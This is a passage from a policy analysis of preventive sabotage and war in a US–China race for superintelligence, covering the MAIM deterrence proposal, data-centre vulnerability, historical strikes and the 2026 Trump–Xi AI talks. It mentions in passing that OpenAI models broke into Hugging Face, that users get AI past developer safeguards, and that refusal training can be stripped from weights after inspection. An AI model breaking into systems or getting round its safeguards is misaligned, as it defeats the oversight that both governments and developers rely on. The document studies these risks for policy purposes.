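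*Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, a RAND study, lists much the same factors in a passage that Clark (2025) quotes in *Import AI 430*. These are the nature of the expected shift in power, how well preventive action would work, what the rival would lose by taking it, and whether conflict with the competitor seems inevitable anyway. If AI spreads slowly through the economy and the armed forces, a rival has time to catch up and expects to lose less by waiting.

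The threshold is very sensitive to the assumptions:

| Case | Change from the starting case | Belief needed |
|---|---|---|
| Starting case | None | 22% |
| Covert sabotage | 20% chance of success, cost of 2 | 11% |
| Delay only | Success avoids 30 of the loss, not 90 | 67% |
| Conventional retaliation | 20% chance of losing another 50 | 44% |
| Nuclear retaliation | 5% chance of losing another 450 | 72% |
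| Cost of error | Another 15 lost if there was no real bid | 42% |

Sabotage that fails four times in five can still be worth trying if the rival would lose little by trying and the sabotage is hard to trace. Open attack is much harder to justify. If the chance of nuclear retaliation were 8 percent instead of 5, the expected loss would reach 46, more than the 45 that acting could gain even if the leading state's bid were certain to succeed. Acting would never be justified for a rival that could only delay the leading state and also faced the conventional retaliation in the table.

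How much a rival gains by delaying its competitor depends on the gap between them. Chinese developers learn a great deal from American work as it appears, so stopping American progress would slow China's too. A seven-month setback therefore might not erase the whole American lead, even if that lead is about seven months.

Errors matter because the rival's evidence is poor. An alarm that is right 30 percent of the time, like the one from the imaginary data-centre indicator, would justify an attack under the 22 percent threshold but not under the 42 percent threshold that applies once the government counts the harm of attacking a state that was not making a bid. That harm could easily be larger than 15, because the victim might respond by starting the project that the attacker had wrongly suspected.

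Waiting for better evidence can be the best choice even when action would already pay. Suppose officials put the chance of a successful bid at 30 percent, so that acting now is worth 0.3 × 45 − 10 = 3.5. If a year of watching would tell them for certain, they would pay the cost of acting only in the 30 percent of cases where the danger was real. Even if the chance of stopping the bid had halved to 25 percent by then, waiting would be worth

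0.3 × (0.25 × 90 − 10) = 3.75

or slightly more than acting now. If that chance had fallen to 20 percent, waiting would be worth only 2.4. A government that believes its window is closing quickly will therefore be the most tempted to act on weak evidence.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

In March 2025, Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google head Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI, based their concept of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) on this temptation. They argue that the threat of sabotage should deter any state from seeking sole control of superintelligence. They named it after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War situation in which neither side could attack without suffering devastating retaliation.

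The proposal starts from the claim that a rival is in danger whether or not the leading state can control its superintelligence. A controlled one could serve as a weapon against the rival, while an uncontrolled one could threaten everybody. Delaney divides the rest of the argument into three claims, using the United States as the leading state and China as the rival:

1. China will expect to lose nearly all its power if America alone has superintelligence.
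2. China will then sabotage or attack American AI projects to prevent this.
3. America will back down rather than risk a world war.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang claim that MAIM already describes the AI powers' situation, because sabotaging a project is much easier than protecting one. Hendrycks and Khoja add that intelligence agencies and cyber commands don't need a theory of superintelligence to prepare, since they routinely spy on competitors' technology and plan to disrupt it. States plausibly have these capabilities, but this does not show that any government has decided to use them, and deterrence depends on the leading state believing that a rival would.

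The proposal envisages a ladder of responses, so that a rival can show growing alarm without starting a war:

- espionage
- covert sabotage
- open cyberattacks
- physical attacks on data centres or their power supply
- wider hostilities

Delaney's version of the ladder extends to the use of nuclear weapons, and he expects actions to become much less likely as they become more severe. In a comment on one critique, a defender of MAIM argues that stealing a model's weights is also a kind of sabotage, because it narrows the gap that makes the leading state dangerous.

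MAIM is also a recommendation. Its supporters want states to agree on which projects are intolerable, let others inspect their data centres, and avoid protecting AI projects so heavily that nobody could stop them. They hope a mutual threat of sabotage would give governments a reason to accept inspections they would otherwise refuse.

### Red lines

AI improves in many small steps, so a rival may never get a warning as clear as an approaching missile. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, argue that a leading state could use "salami slicing", adding a little computing power or capability at a time so that no single step seemed worth a war. If the United States led, China would have to decide how much progress to tolerate before acting, and Washington would have to guess that limit.

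Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM does have a red line. They call it an intelligence recursion, meaning fully autonomous AI research in which a huge fleet of AIs designs the next generation. They also argue that deterrence doesn't need exact lines. American generals have said they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons. They haven't specified how destructive it would have to be, and no country has taken down the American power grid. Delaney makes a similar point about NATO and Russian aircraft. Russia doesn't know exactly what would make NATO shoot one down, but it would probably be bolder if it knew NATO never would.

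Ambiguity can deter, but the proposed red line has become harder to use. METR credits AI with much of the recent speedup at Anthropic, but people still ran the research, so no recursion had begun by Hendrycks and Khoja's definition. A rival that waited for full autonomy might act only after much of the acceleration had happened. If it acted on partial automation, it would be attacking over something that nearly every AI company now does. The rival would also have to find out what was happening inside the laboratory, which outsiders have struggled to do.

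### Would sabotage work?

Hendrycks and Khoja think AI projects are easy targets. The most advanced ones need billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in buildings too large and hot to put underground easily. The supply chains for the best chips are fragile enough for a powerful state to block them for months or years, and most laboratories have lax security. Wildeford and Delaney are less sure, because the leading state can rebuild a data centre or move a training run elsewhere, and a cyberattack might do little lasting damage.

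The Iran war provides some evidence about physical attacks. In March 2026 Iranian drones struck two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and damaged a third in Bahrain, according to AP's *Iranian strikes on Amazon data centers highlight industry’s vulnerability to physical disasters* (2026). The buildings had guards, fences and cameras, which do not stop drones. The disruption at first seemed local and limited, but six months later Amazon said it could not recover data held only in one of its three UAE zones, and its Bahrain region was effectively offline, Haranas (2026) reports in *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*.

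Iran's drone strikes on Amazon's data centers support both sides of the argument. A country far weaker than China wrecked large computing facilities, and the damage lasted much longer than early reports suggested. But Amazon kept running elsewhere and still planned to spend $220 billion on infrastructure in 2026. Iran was also not trying to stop an AI project. *AI data centers have become sitting ducks in the Iran war* (Goldman, 2026) describes the strikes as part of a strategy of responding to military power by inflicting economic harm.

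A rival would need a very large attack to cripple American AI. The United States has about sixteen times as much computing power as China, so an attack would have to destroy about 94 percent of it to bring it down to China's level. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, doubts that either country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Stopping one dangerous project could take far less, if only a few sites could run it and the rival knew which ones. The rival would also have to act before anyone copied the finished model elsewhere, because a copy of the model's weights could survive the destruction of the site that produced them.

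Mazarr, a political scientist at RAND, argues that if the leading state reached superintelligence before an attack, it might be able to block the attack, so the threat would fail when the rival needed it. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the process would take months or years, but that would give enough time only to a rival that notices early and decides quickly.

Sabotage might also slow a leading state without deterring it. Iskander Rehman, Mazarr and Karl Mueller pointed out in an earlier critique that a state which gives up its AI programme loses about as much as one whose programme is sabotaged, so it may as well carry on and hope to escape sabotage. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the leading state would have to divert money and effort from research to protection if it carried on. They add that a state which refused inspections and ignored early sabotage would reveal its intentions, and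 its rivals could then justify stronger steps. Their answer plausibly explains how MAIM might slow a bid for dominance, but it leaves open the possibility that a determined state would not stop until its rivals took those stronger steps, which are the most likely to start a war.

### Escalation

A rival has to expect retaliation even for attacks that kill nobody. Wildeford and Delaney note that the American nuclear posture review of 2018 left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. Hendrycks and Khoja cite the same kind of warning as proof that vague threats deter. But to the extent that such warnings deter attacks on the power grid, they should also deter attacks on data centres, many of which serve banks, hospitals and the armed forces as well as AI laboratories. That would make MAIM's threat of sabotage less credible.

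Those who defend such sabotage regard it as self-defence, because they see a bid for total power as the real act of aggression. They also expect opinion to shift as the danger becomes clearer. Norms can change quickly, and mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930. But they would have to change in China and the United States together. If China came to see a training run as an act of war while the United States still saw it as ordinary business, Americans would experience China's response as an unprovoked attack.

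Delaney thinks an escalation ladder would help, because China would begin with minor sabotage and leave time to negotiate before doing anything worse. But covert action is a poor way to send a message. If American engineers thought a failed training run was an accident, Washington would learn nothing about what China would tolerate. If China claimed responsibility, it would lose the deniability that made sabotage low-risk. Hendrycks and Khoja are right that an attack can stop a project without anyone knowing who did it, but a state that hopes to negotiate a halt has to tell its opponent that it wants one.

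Mazarr's most fundamental objection is that MAIM reverses the logic of mutual assured destruction, which kept the peace during the Cold War because neither side could gain by attacking first. Under MAIM, attacking first would be the normal way to keep order. Each side would watch the other's laboratories with near paranoia, and a false alarm could start a war. The inspections that Hendrycks and Khoja propose might well calm these fears, but states could adopt them without threatening to sabotage each other.

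### Should the leading state protect its data centres?

The two camps give opposite practical advice. The RAND study that Clark quotes recommends dispersed, hardened and redundant data centres, so that AGI development does not depend on a few vulnerable sites. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also recommends that the United States make its AI ecosystem more resilient, to avoid disaster rather than to win a race. MAIM depends on some vulnerability, so its supporters warn that heavy protection could look like an escalation. According to Delaney, someone who wanted MAIM to work might even favour stopping short of the strongest cybersecurity and putting data centres in remote places, where sabotage would kill fewer people.

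Mueller, in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, sorts the ways to avert an attack into three types, each affecting a different part of the preventive-action rule. Protection lowers the chance that an attack works. Threats of retaliation increase the harm a rival expects to suffer if it attacks, though they work poorly against covert attacks because the victim may not know whom to punish. Reassurance makes the rival less afraid of what will happen if it does nothing.

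Protection probably makes an attack less likely once it is in place, but building it could prompt one. Suppose that hardening will cut the rival's chance of success from 50 percent to 10 percent over the next two years. After that, an attack could gain the rival at most 0.1 × 90 = 9, less than the 10 it would lose by attacking, so an attack would not be worthwhile. A rival that sees the construction under way would know that it must act soon or not at all. Dispersing computing power gradually and for ordinary commercial reasons would put less time pressure on a rival than moving a secret project into a mountain. Technical progress may lead to some dispersal anyway, if developers find good ways to train one model across many distant sites, but for now the largest projects still depend on big, visible campuses.

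### Past attacks on weapons programmes

Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM with American efforts to stop Iran from building nuclear weapons. Several states have attacked or sabotaged a nuclear programme, or thought hard about doing so, and the results vary:

| Case | What happened | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Iraq, 1981 | Israel bombed the Osirak reactor | Iraq began a secret effort to enrich uranium and was much closer to a bomb a decade later |
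| Syria, 2007 | Israel bombed a reactor | Syria did not retaliate or, as far as anyone knows, rebuild |
| Iran, about 2010 | The Stuxnet computer worm damaged roughly 1,000 centrifuges | Iran replaced them and later expanded its programme |
| China, 1963–64 | American officials considered attacking its nuclear sites and decided against it | China tested a bomb in October 1964 |
| China, 1969 | Soviet officials hinted at an attack during a border conflict | No attack came, and China kept its weapons |

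The bombing of Iraq's Osirak reactor is the most worrying case for supporters of sabotage. The historian Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer found that Iraq's nuclear work had been drifting, and that the bombing pushed Saddam Hussein into a determined, secret pursuit of the bomb. A leading state that lost a data centre might react the same way. American AI is still mostly a commercial business, and an attack could turn it into the guarded national project that Beijing would have most reason to fear.

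None of the countries that suffered these attacks could retaliate with nuclear weapons. Both superpowers held back from attacking China, although it had no bomb in 1963 and only a small arsenal in 1969. The United States also declined to attack the Soviet Union before the first Soviet nuclear test in 1949, even though some prominent Americans called for an attack. Governments are evidently reluctant to start a war over a weapon that does not exist yet, especially against a large country.

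These cases are too few, and too different from AI, to yield a reliable success rate. States choose the attacks that look easiest, so harder ones would probably fail more often. But a delay could matter more in AI than it did in the nuclear cases. An Iraqi bomb would have been about as dangerous in 1995 as in 1985, whereas a leading AI developer that lost a year might lose its lead.

### How likely is preventive war?

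Patell and Guest note that experts differ enormously on how likely a rival is to sabotage or attack, and place Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang at the high extreme. RAND's researchers are much more sceptical. A RAND study based on Burdette and Demelash's working paper, *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, examined three scenarios and concluded that the probability of war is low in absolute terms.

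The RAND study also found that an attack to preserve a monopoly on AGI is more likely than an attack to prevent one. The most likely attacker would then be the leading state, striking a rival that was about to catch up. This is plausible because a state that already has AGI knows what the technology can do, has something definite to lose, and may have gained better weapons from it, while a state trying to stop someone else's AGI has to act on a forecast. For China, closing the gap could therefore be dangerous too, if Washington believed it was about to lose a decisive advantage.

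The RAND researchers write that leaders of the weaker state might "roll the iron dice" and attack if they expected a permanent shift in power that left them at the mercy of enemies committed to their destruction, and thought that force could prevent it without a general war. They would have to believe all of this at once. Public evidence suggests that leaders in Beijing believe at most a small part of it, since they complain of American dominance but show no sign of expecting an imminent defeat.

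Rendall and colleagues give further reasons to doubt that a rival would attack. Superintelligence is still theoretical, and policymakers with no experience of it are likely to dismiss it as science fiction. An attack also might not eliminate the other side's programme. Finally, they find it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war with a nuclear power to stop something that looks as harmless as training a computer model.

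The United States accepted a risk of nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis. In October 1962 President Kennedy blockaded Cuba to force out Soviet missiles, although the United States had far more nuclear weapons than the Soviet Union and would have kept its lead even if the missiles had stayed. A rival facing a decisive AI advantage would have more at stake. But the crisis also suggests that leaders who are that frightened may still hold back from attacking. Kennedy chose a blockade over the air strikes that many of his advisers first wanted. The Soviets then removed their missiles in return for an American promise not to invade Cuba, and the United States quietly withdrew its own missiles from Turkey. Kennedy also had photographs of the missiles, while a rival would probably lack equally convincing evidence of an intelligence explosion.

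Delaney offers actual numbers. He puts about 70 percent on China expecting to lose nearly all its power, 60 percent on its then taking action that delays American AI by at least six months, and 60 percent on America backing down. Multiplied together, these give

0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6 ≈ 0.25

or a 25 percent chance that MAIM works as a description of events. His first two figures alone imply a 42 percent chance of sabotage serious enough to cost the United States six months. That sounds very far from RAND's view, but Delaney counts cyberattacks and deniable sabotage as well as missiles, while RAND is mainly estimating the probability of war. Someone could agree with both. The 70 percent figure looks high on the present evidence from Beijing, though Delaney bases it partly on how much more China's leaders will understand about AI in the coming years. If it were 30 percent, the chance of serious sabotage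 would fall to 18 percent.

Mazarr thinks the danger will stay low because superintelligence will arrive in many small steps and unevenly across fields, so neither side will face a single moment of defeat. He expects leaders to see this, and finds that neither government is thinking in terms of preventive war so far. His case depends heavily on progress being gradual. Rendall and colleagues think an attack would be especially likely if the other side's AI were visibly going through an intelligence explosion. Miles Brundage, another contributor to the volume by Kreps and colleagues, warns that a state which thought its nuclear deterrent was about to fail might feel it had to strike first. A weak AI power with a large arsenal could reach that point sooner than China. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that Russia might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of stealing or disrupting the best American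 models.

Open attacks on data centres may be most likely during a war that begins for some other reason. Much of the world's supply of advanced chips comes from Taiwan, which China claims, and Rendall and colleagues expect an AI race to make a crisis there more likely to end in war. If China and the United States were already fighting over the island, striking AI facilities would add fewer risks, and Delaney thinks it would seem much less outlandish. In the preventive-action rule, if the harm a state expects to suffer from acting falls from 10 to 3, the confidence it needs before acting falls from 22 percent to about 7 percent. Officials who had long rejected an attack could then come to favour one without learning anything new about AI.

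## When would a rival bargain or accept assurances?

Sabotage and war can stop a competitor but also harm the state that resorts to them, and a rival might get much of the same protection from an agreement. The two governments could limit what they build, or the leading state could keep building but promise not to use its AI to dominate anyone. Trump and Xi discussed AI at all three of their meetings in 2026, and so far they have agreed mainly to keep talking.

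### Why a rival might want a deal

A state that expects to fall further behind has good reason to want limits on both sides. Suppose Chinese officials expect the American lead to grow from seven months to eighteen. A treaty that held both countries where they are would keep China seven months behind, which has been its average gap since 2023. China could use the time to put existing AI into its factories, an area where it is strong.

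Fear of losing control of AI is another reason for China to bargain, because American caution would help protect China even if it never caught up. Beijing would also need to tell accidents from attacks. If the OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face in July had broken into a Chinese bank instead, Beijing might have had only hours to decide whether Washington had ordered the break-in.

China could also trade restraint for chips. Chris McGuire, who led American policy on China and AI at the National Security Council under President Biden, thinks Beijing's real aim is to get chips. According to his account in Tech Times' *Trump and Xi Signal AI Safety Protocol Talks* (2026), American experts in the AI talks at the time wanted to discuss safety, while Chinese experts wanted to discuss export controls. He concludes that Beijing "will not negotiate in good faith on AI safety". That may be too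 pessimistic, because a government can keep its side of a bargain even if it cares only about what it gets in return.

But Washington may have less to offer than it once did. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent says China has placed few orders for Nvidia's second-tier H200, the best chip it can buy under licence, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* reports that Trump has suggested selling China the better Blackwell chips in two or three years, when they are no longer the most advanced. Beijing might care more about the machines that make chips. The MATCH Act, introduced in Congress in April, would restrict their sale to China, and Chim Lee of the Economist Intelligence Unit told CNA that such limits would probably be "a pretty big red line".

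### Why it might refuse

The same treaty looks much worse to a rival that expects to catch up. If Chinese officials thought they could close the gap in two years, a freeze would turn a temporary disadvantage into a lasting one. They might also suspect that Washington would write the terms in its own favor. Bessent said in May that America could hold AI talks with China "because we are in the lead", according to Tech Times. In September China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, said that fairness between the two countries means not seeking "unilateral absolute advantage", according to Xinhua's *Xi's state visit leads to new progress in constructive China-U.S. relationship* (2026). Beijing could cite that principle to reject any agreement meant to preserve an American lead.

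A freeze benefits the leading state if its lead would otherwise shrink, and the trailing state if that lead would otherwise grow. So if both governments make the same forecast, one of them will expect to lose from a freeze and will refuse it. If each is confident about its own progress, both will refuse. A freeze suits both only if each expects the other to progress faster, or if both fear accidents more than they fear each other.

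In September, people on both sides sounded confident. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports that Trump said the American lead was "at least a year, maybe a year and a half" and that China wanted to stop American progress. According to Asia Times (2026), Chinese state media and commentators said Washington had asked for AI talks because it feared China was gaining the upper hand.

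A rival such as China would also worry about cheating. If it stopped its own work while the leading state carried on in secret, it would end up worse off than if it had never signed an agreement. But inspections thorough enough to rule this out would show foreign officials where China keeps its best chips, and those officials could use the information to choose targets.

### Promising restraint

Patell and Guest ask how the United States could keep building AI and still convince other countries that it would not use a decisive advantage to threaten their survival, which they call "trampling" them. They argue that this kind of promise should be weighed against other ways to avoid a preventive war, but do not claim it is the best one. The promise would benefit the United States, since a preventive war would do it great harm even if it won. The United States made a similar choice at times during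 the Cold War, when it designed its nuclear forces for stability rather than victory.

The commitment problem makes such a promise hard to believe, and decisive AI worsens the problem in two ways. The first is the *power-shift problem*, in which penalties that look large today may look trivial to a state once AI has made it far richer and stronger. The second is the *type-shift problem*, in which leaders who mean to keep the promise may be replaced by others who don't, or their own aims may change, perhaps because of the power itself.

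Talk alone costs nothing, so states try to make their promises believable by attaching a cost. Patell and Guest take four ways of doing this from the political scientist Kai Quek:

| Signal | When the state pays | Example | Could it restrain a state that wants to dominate? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later, and only if it breaks the promise | A public pledge that would be embarrassing to break | Yes, if the penalty is large enough |
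| Sunk cost | Now, whatever it does later | The expense of mobilising troops | No |
| Instalment cost | Later, whatever it does | The upkeep of a foreign base | No |
| Reducible cost | Now, but it recovers the cost by keeping the promise | Assets that a third party holds | Yes, if the assets are valuable enough |

Sunk costs fail to signal restraint because an aggressive government would spend more than a restrained one to avoid a preventive war. Suppose such a war would cost the United States 30, and that dominating China would be worth 100 to an aggressive American government but nothing to a restrained one. The restrained government would spend up to 30 on a signal that prevented the war. The aggressive one would spend up to 130, because avoiding war also gives it the chance to dominate. Any signal expensive enough to deter the aggressive government would also deter the restrained one,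 so China can't tell from the spending which kind of government it faces. Instalment costs fail in the same way.

### How large must the penalty be?

A penalty for breaking the promise can work, but only if it is at least as large as the gain from domination. In the model that Patell and Guest use, the condition is

V ≤ m

where V is what an aggressive government would gain by dominating its rival and m is what it would lose by breaking its word. If V is 100 and the damage to America's reputation is 5, an aggressive government breaks the promise and comes out 95 ahead. If it would also forfeit assets worth 115, the total penalty is 120, and it does better to keep its word. China would not need to know which kind of government it faced, because the penalty would restrain both.

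A power shift can undermine this deterrent by raising V, the value of domination. If AI raised V to 1,000 by the time the United States had to choose, a penalty of 120 would be too small to deter it. The penalty also has to be likely. If the United States had an even chance of escaping it, the expected penalty would be only 60, less than the original V of 100.

Damage to its reputation is a weak penalty for a dominant state that breaks a promise. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to China, especially if they benefited. Foreign governments normally punish a broken promise the next time the offender needs something from them, but a dominant state might need nothing. Patell and Guest think some penalty would remain, since a country might prefer being an admired source of prosperity to ruling as a tyrant. But they think it probably wouldn't be enough to make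 a pledge credible by itself.

The type-shift problem puts a limit on how much risk a rival can accept. Suppose an attack would certainly stop the American project. China would then hold back only if

p ≤ c / L

where p is the chance that a restrained America turns aggressive, c is the cost to China of attacking and L is its loss if dominated. With a cost of 10 and a loss of 90, the limit is about 11 percent. Suppose each change of president brings a 10 percent chance of someone who would use the advantage. The risk is 10 percent after one change, just inside the limit, but 1 − 0.9² = 19 percent after two. If an attack had only an even chance of working, the limit would double to 22 percent, and China could accept two changes of president but not three.

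Assurances that depend on particular leaders may not outlast their time in office. According to CNA, Trump told Xi in November that they would never have a problem "as long as you and I are in charge of things", but Trump's term ends in January 2029.

### Taking the option away

A promise needs no penalty to enforce it if the leading state cannot break it. Patell and Guest call measures that make a promise impossible to break "foreclosure guarantees". For example, the United States might build AI that lacks the abilities needed for trampling, such as designing weapons that nobody can counter. Or it might build AI that has these abilities but refuses to use them against another country, whoever gives the order.

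Both are beyond current methods. Users still get AI systems to do things the developers tried to prevent. An AI with no dangerous military skills might still speed up ordinary research that someone could turn into weapons, or help build a successor without the restriction. Each generation of AI would then have to refuse to work on any successor that lacked it. But if engineers made AI that hard to change, they might be unable to correct its mistakes.

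The rival would also have to believe that the AI systems it knows about are safe and that no others exist, both of which are very hard to check. An inspector might test a model and find that it refuses every dangerous request, but anyone with the model's weights can easily remove the training that makes it refuse after the inspector leaves.

A small error in counting chips can hide a large project. China's computing power is estimated at 2.7 million H100 equivalents and America's at sixteen times that, or about 43 million. At 40 percent efficiency, one percent of America's computing power could do 10²⁶ operations in about a week, so inspectors who accounted for the other 99 percent could miss a training run as large as some of those behind 2026's best models. One percent of China's would need about three and a half months for the same run, so the same standard of inspection would protect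 Washington much better than Beijing. A secret bid for superintelligence would need far more than one training run, which would give inspectors more than one chance to notice it, but Beijing would still want a very thorough count.

### Three ways to make a promise more believable

The simplest measure is to write respect for other countries' sovereignty into model specifications, the documents in which developers set out how their AI should behave. The United States has already promised to respect sovereignty in the UN Charter and in the Shanghai Communiqué, its 1972 statement with China. Developers could train their models to refuse to help break those promises.

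A Chinese official could read a published specification and test the released models against it, but could not tell whether the Pentagon used a version without the rule. The main benefit is probably that someone would have to order the rule's removal and engineers would have to carry it out, so more people could object or leak the news. That could help prevent a hasty decision, but would do much less to stop a government that has planned for years to break its word.

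Institutional checks could increase the friction. Patell and Guest suggest public procedures for changing a specification, audits whenever someone removes a safeguard, and senior appointees with a record of caution about using force. The Secretary of Defense can currently waive normal reporting on the most secret weapons programmes, so that only a few committee leaders and staff hear about them. Patell and Guest suggest that Congress could forbid such waivers for weapons that AI helped to design, and require the president to consult it before a first strike, including a covert one.

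Laws like these are public and outlast a president, which makes them one of the better answers to the type-shift problem. Their wording would matter, though. A 2014 bill on war powers covered combat that involved members of the armed forces and lasted more than a week, but an AI-run strike might involve no soldiers and be over in an hour. Presidents have also got around existing limits, as when Trump bombed Iran's nuclear sites in 2025 without asking Congress. A Chinese analyst who remembered that would give a new consultation law limited weight. New rules for AI weapons might even alarm Beijing by suggesting that such weapons were close.

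Escrow is the most ambitious of the three measures. The United States would hand valuable assets to a third party and lose them if it broke its promise. Money would work badly, because the United States could wait until it got the money back and then attack. Computing power is more promising, because the United States could keep many of its chips in a country it does not control and use them remotely for as long as it liked. The host could seize or destroy the chips if the United States attacked anyone. American cloud companies already run data centres abroad, but the host countries have no agreement to punish the United States on China's behalf.

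The size of the deposit is hard to set. A tenth of American computing power would be about 4.3 million H100 equivalents, more than China's entire stock. At $30,000 each, they would be worth about $130 billion, or less than half a percent of what the American economy produces in a year. Congress would probably refuse to put so much at risk, yet a government that expected to dominate the world could accept the loss. America might also use its new weapons to take the chips back. But the host could destroy the chips as soon as an attack began, so America would have to strike the rival and the host at the same moment, which is harder than striking only one.

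Patell and Guest also discuss weapons that can fire only after an enemy attacks, and switches that would cut power to American military data centres if America struck first. They accept that Washington is very unlikely to agree to anything like this today.

### Why uncertainty helps

If China were sure that America would gain a decisive advantage and wanted to use it, these measures would probably not be enough. But China is not sure of either, and a doubtful rival needs much less reassurance. In the earlier example of preventive action, with an even chance of success, China acts only if it puts the chance of being dominated above 22 percent. The table shows how likely it could think America was to misuse the advantage and still hold back:

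| Chance that America gains a decisive advantage | Highest acceptable chance that America would use it to dominate |
|---|---|
| 100% | 22% |
| 64% | 35% |
| 30% | 74% |
| 20% | Any |

Suppose an official puts the chance that America gains a decisive advantage at 30 percent, and the chance that it would then use it at 80 percent. The combined risk is 24 percent, which is just enough for the official to favour an attack. If a new law or a few years of good behaviour cut the second figure to 70 percent, the risk would fall to 21 percent and the official would change sides, so an assurance that most people would call weak could prevent an attack.

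The promise may not have to last long either. A rival that expects to catch up in two years needs protection only until then, and such a short promise might not have to survive a change of president.

Diplomacy is useful even though it is mostly talk. Regular meetings give Beijing recent evidence about American aims and give Washington some warning if its assurances are not working. The two governments would also have to negotiate any stronger agreement in these meetings.

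### The three meetings of 2026

Trump visited Beijing from May 13 to 15. On the flight home he told reporters that he and Xi had discussed "possibly working together for guardrails" on AI. When they asked which ones, he said "the guardrails that we talk about all the time", according to Tech Times. Four days later the Chinese foreign ministry said the leaders had agreed that their governments would hold a dialogue on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026).

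Both governments also said they wanted "strategic stability". Liu (2026), in *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*, compares their statements and finds that they meant different things by it. Washington emphasised practical deals, while Beijing emphasised a doctrine for the whole relationship. Fudan University in Shanghai (2026) was more hopeful and thought the meeting had helped put AI into a more pragmatic framework.

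The September summit in Washington produced the clearest agreement. The two sides set up an AI dialogue, with another exchange due in November, and agreed to create a channel for communicating about AI incidents. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs lists both points in *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), and the White House fact sheet quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) uses almost the same words. The Chinese list adds that the two militaries will conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible.

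But Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that nobody had said which incidents would be serious enough for the channel, or what each side would tell the other. The two sides also did not agree on a name for the technology. Mint's *US-China AI hotline* reports that the White House said both leaders would call it "super intelligence", while Beijing said only that it "respects the US side's wording". Hindustan Times' *'Respect, fairness, reciprocity'* reports that Xi said the two countries should draw on each other's strengths in AI rather than guard against each other. Trump said he was "not looking to open it up".

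In a speech reported on November 11, Bessent said Washington wanted to use its AI dialogue with China to have the two governments warn each other of serious incidents and exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). Sharing testing methods would be a modest step towards verification, because inspectors can't judge a model until they agree on how to test it.

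Trump and Xi then met for about an hour in Shenzhen on November 19. In the Chinese account reported by Global Times (2026), Xi said the two countries should coordinate against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control. According to Xinhua's Chinese-language report, Trump proposed more cooperation on farm goods, energy and 超级智能 ("superintelligence"), while Xi used the ordinary Chinese term for AI. The report does not mention the incident channel or the exchange due that month. The two sides also agreed to draw up an action plan for the relationship, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026).

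The next day Bessent was more specific, telling CNBC that the leaders had agreed humans "should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", according to AsiaOne. Later in the interview he described a narrower promise, that no "major military operation" should begin without human involvement. The first promise would cover a drone choosing a target, but the second might not. Neither promise appears in the Chinese report, and the White House had not yet published its account when CNA reported on the summit.

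| Meeting | American account | Chinese account | What outsiders could check |
|---|---|---|---|
| May, Beijing | Leaders discussed possible guardrails | Leaders agreed to hold a dialogue | Officials did discuss AI in September |
| September, Washington | Dialogue, incident channel, new name for AI | Dialogue and incident channel | The two texts match, but neither explains how the channel works |
| November, Shenzhen | Humans to take part in military decisions | More coordination, with AI under human control | The Chinese report does not mention military decisions |

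Even a signed promise about military decisions would be hard to verify. A targeting system that waits for an officer's approval looks the same from a satellite as one that doesn't, and a software update could remove that requirement. An officer who had to approve a target every few seconds would also have little real control. Use of the incident channel would be easier to verify, because each government would know whether the other had called after a public accident.

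The new American chip controls came out three days before the Shenzhen meeting and took effect on the day of the meeting. Neither Trump's opening remarks nor the Chinese report mentioned chips. A Chinese official trying to judge American intentions would probably have learned more from the controls than from the talks, because the controls cost American chipmakers sales, while the talks required almost no sacrifice. The controls suggest that Washington means to keep its lead, but not that it would use that lead to dominate China. The official would also have noticed some restraint. American media reported that Trump had put off tougher limits, and he told reporters that "you don't want to insult China just before you get there".

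Beijing also has to work out whose assurances count. Bessent and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick have quarrelled openly over chip exports, and the Democrats won both chambers of Congress on November 3. Guo Shan of Hutong Research told CNA that talks on AI safety had probably become less likely since the scandal over Nvidia chips allegedly diverted to China. Chinese officials can see the fight inside the American government, she said, and "don't really know who they can talk to".
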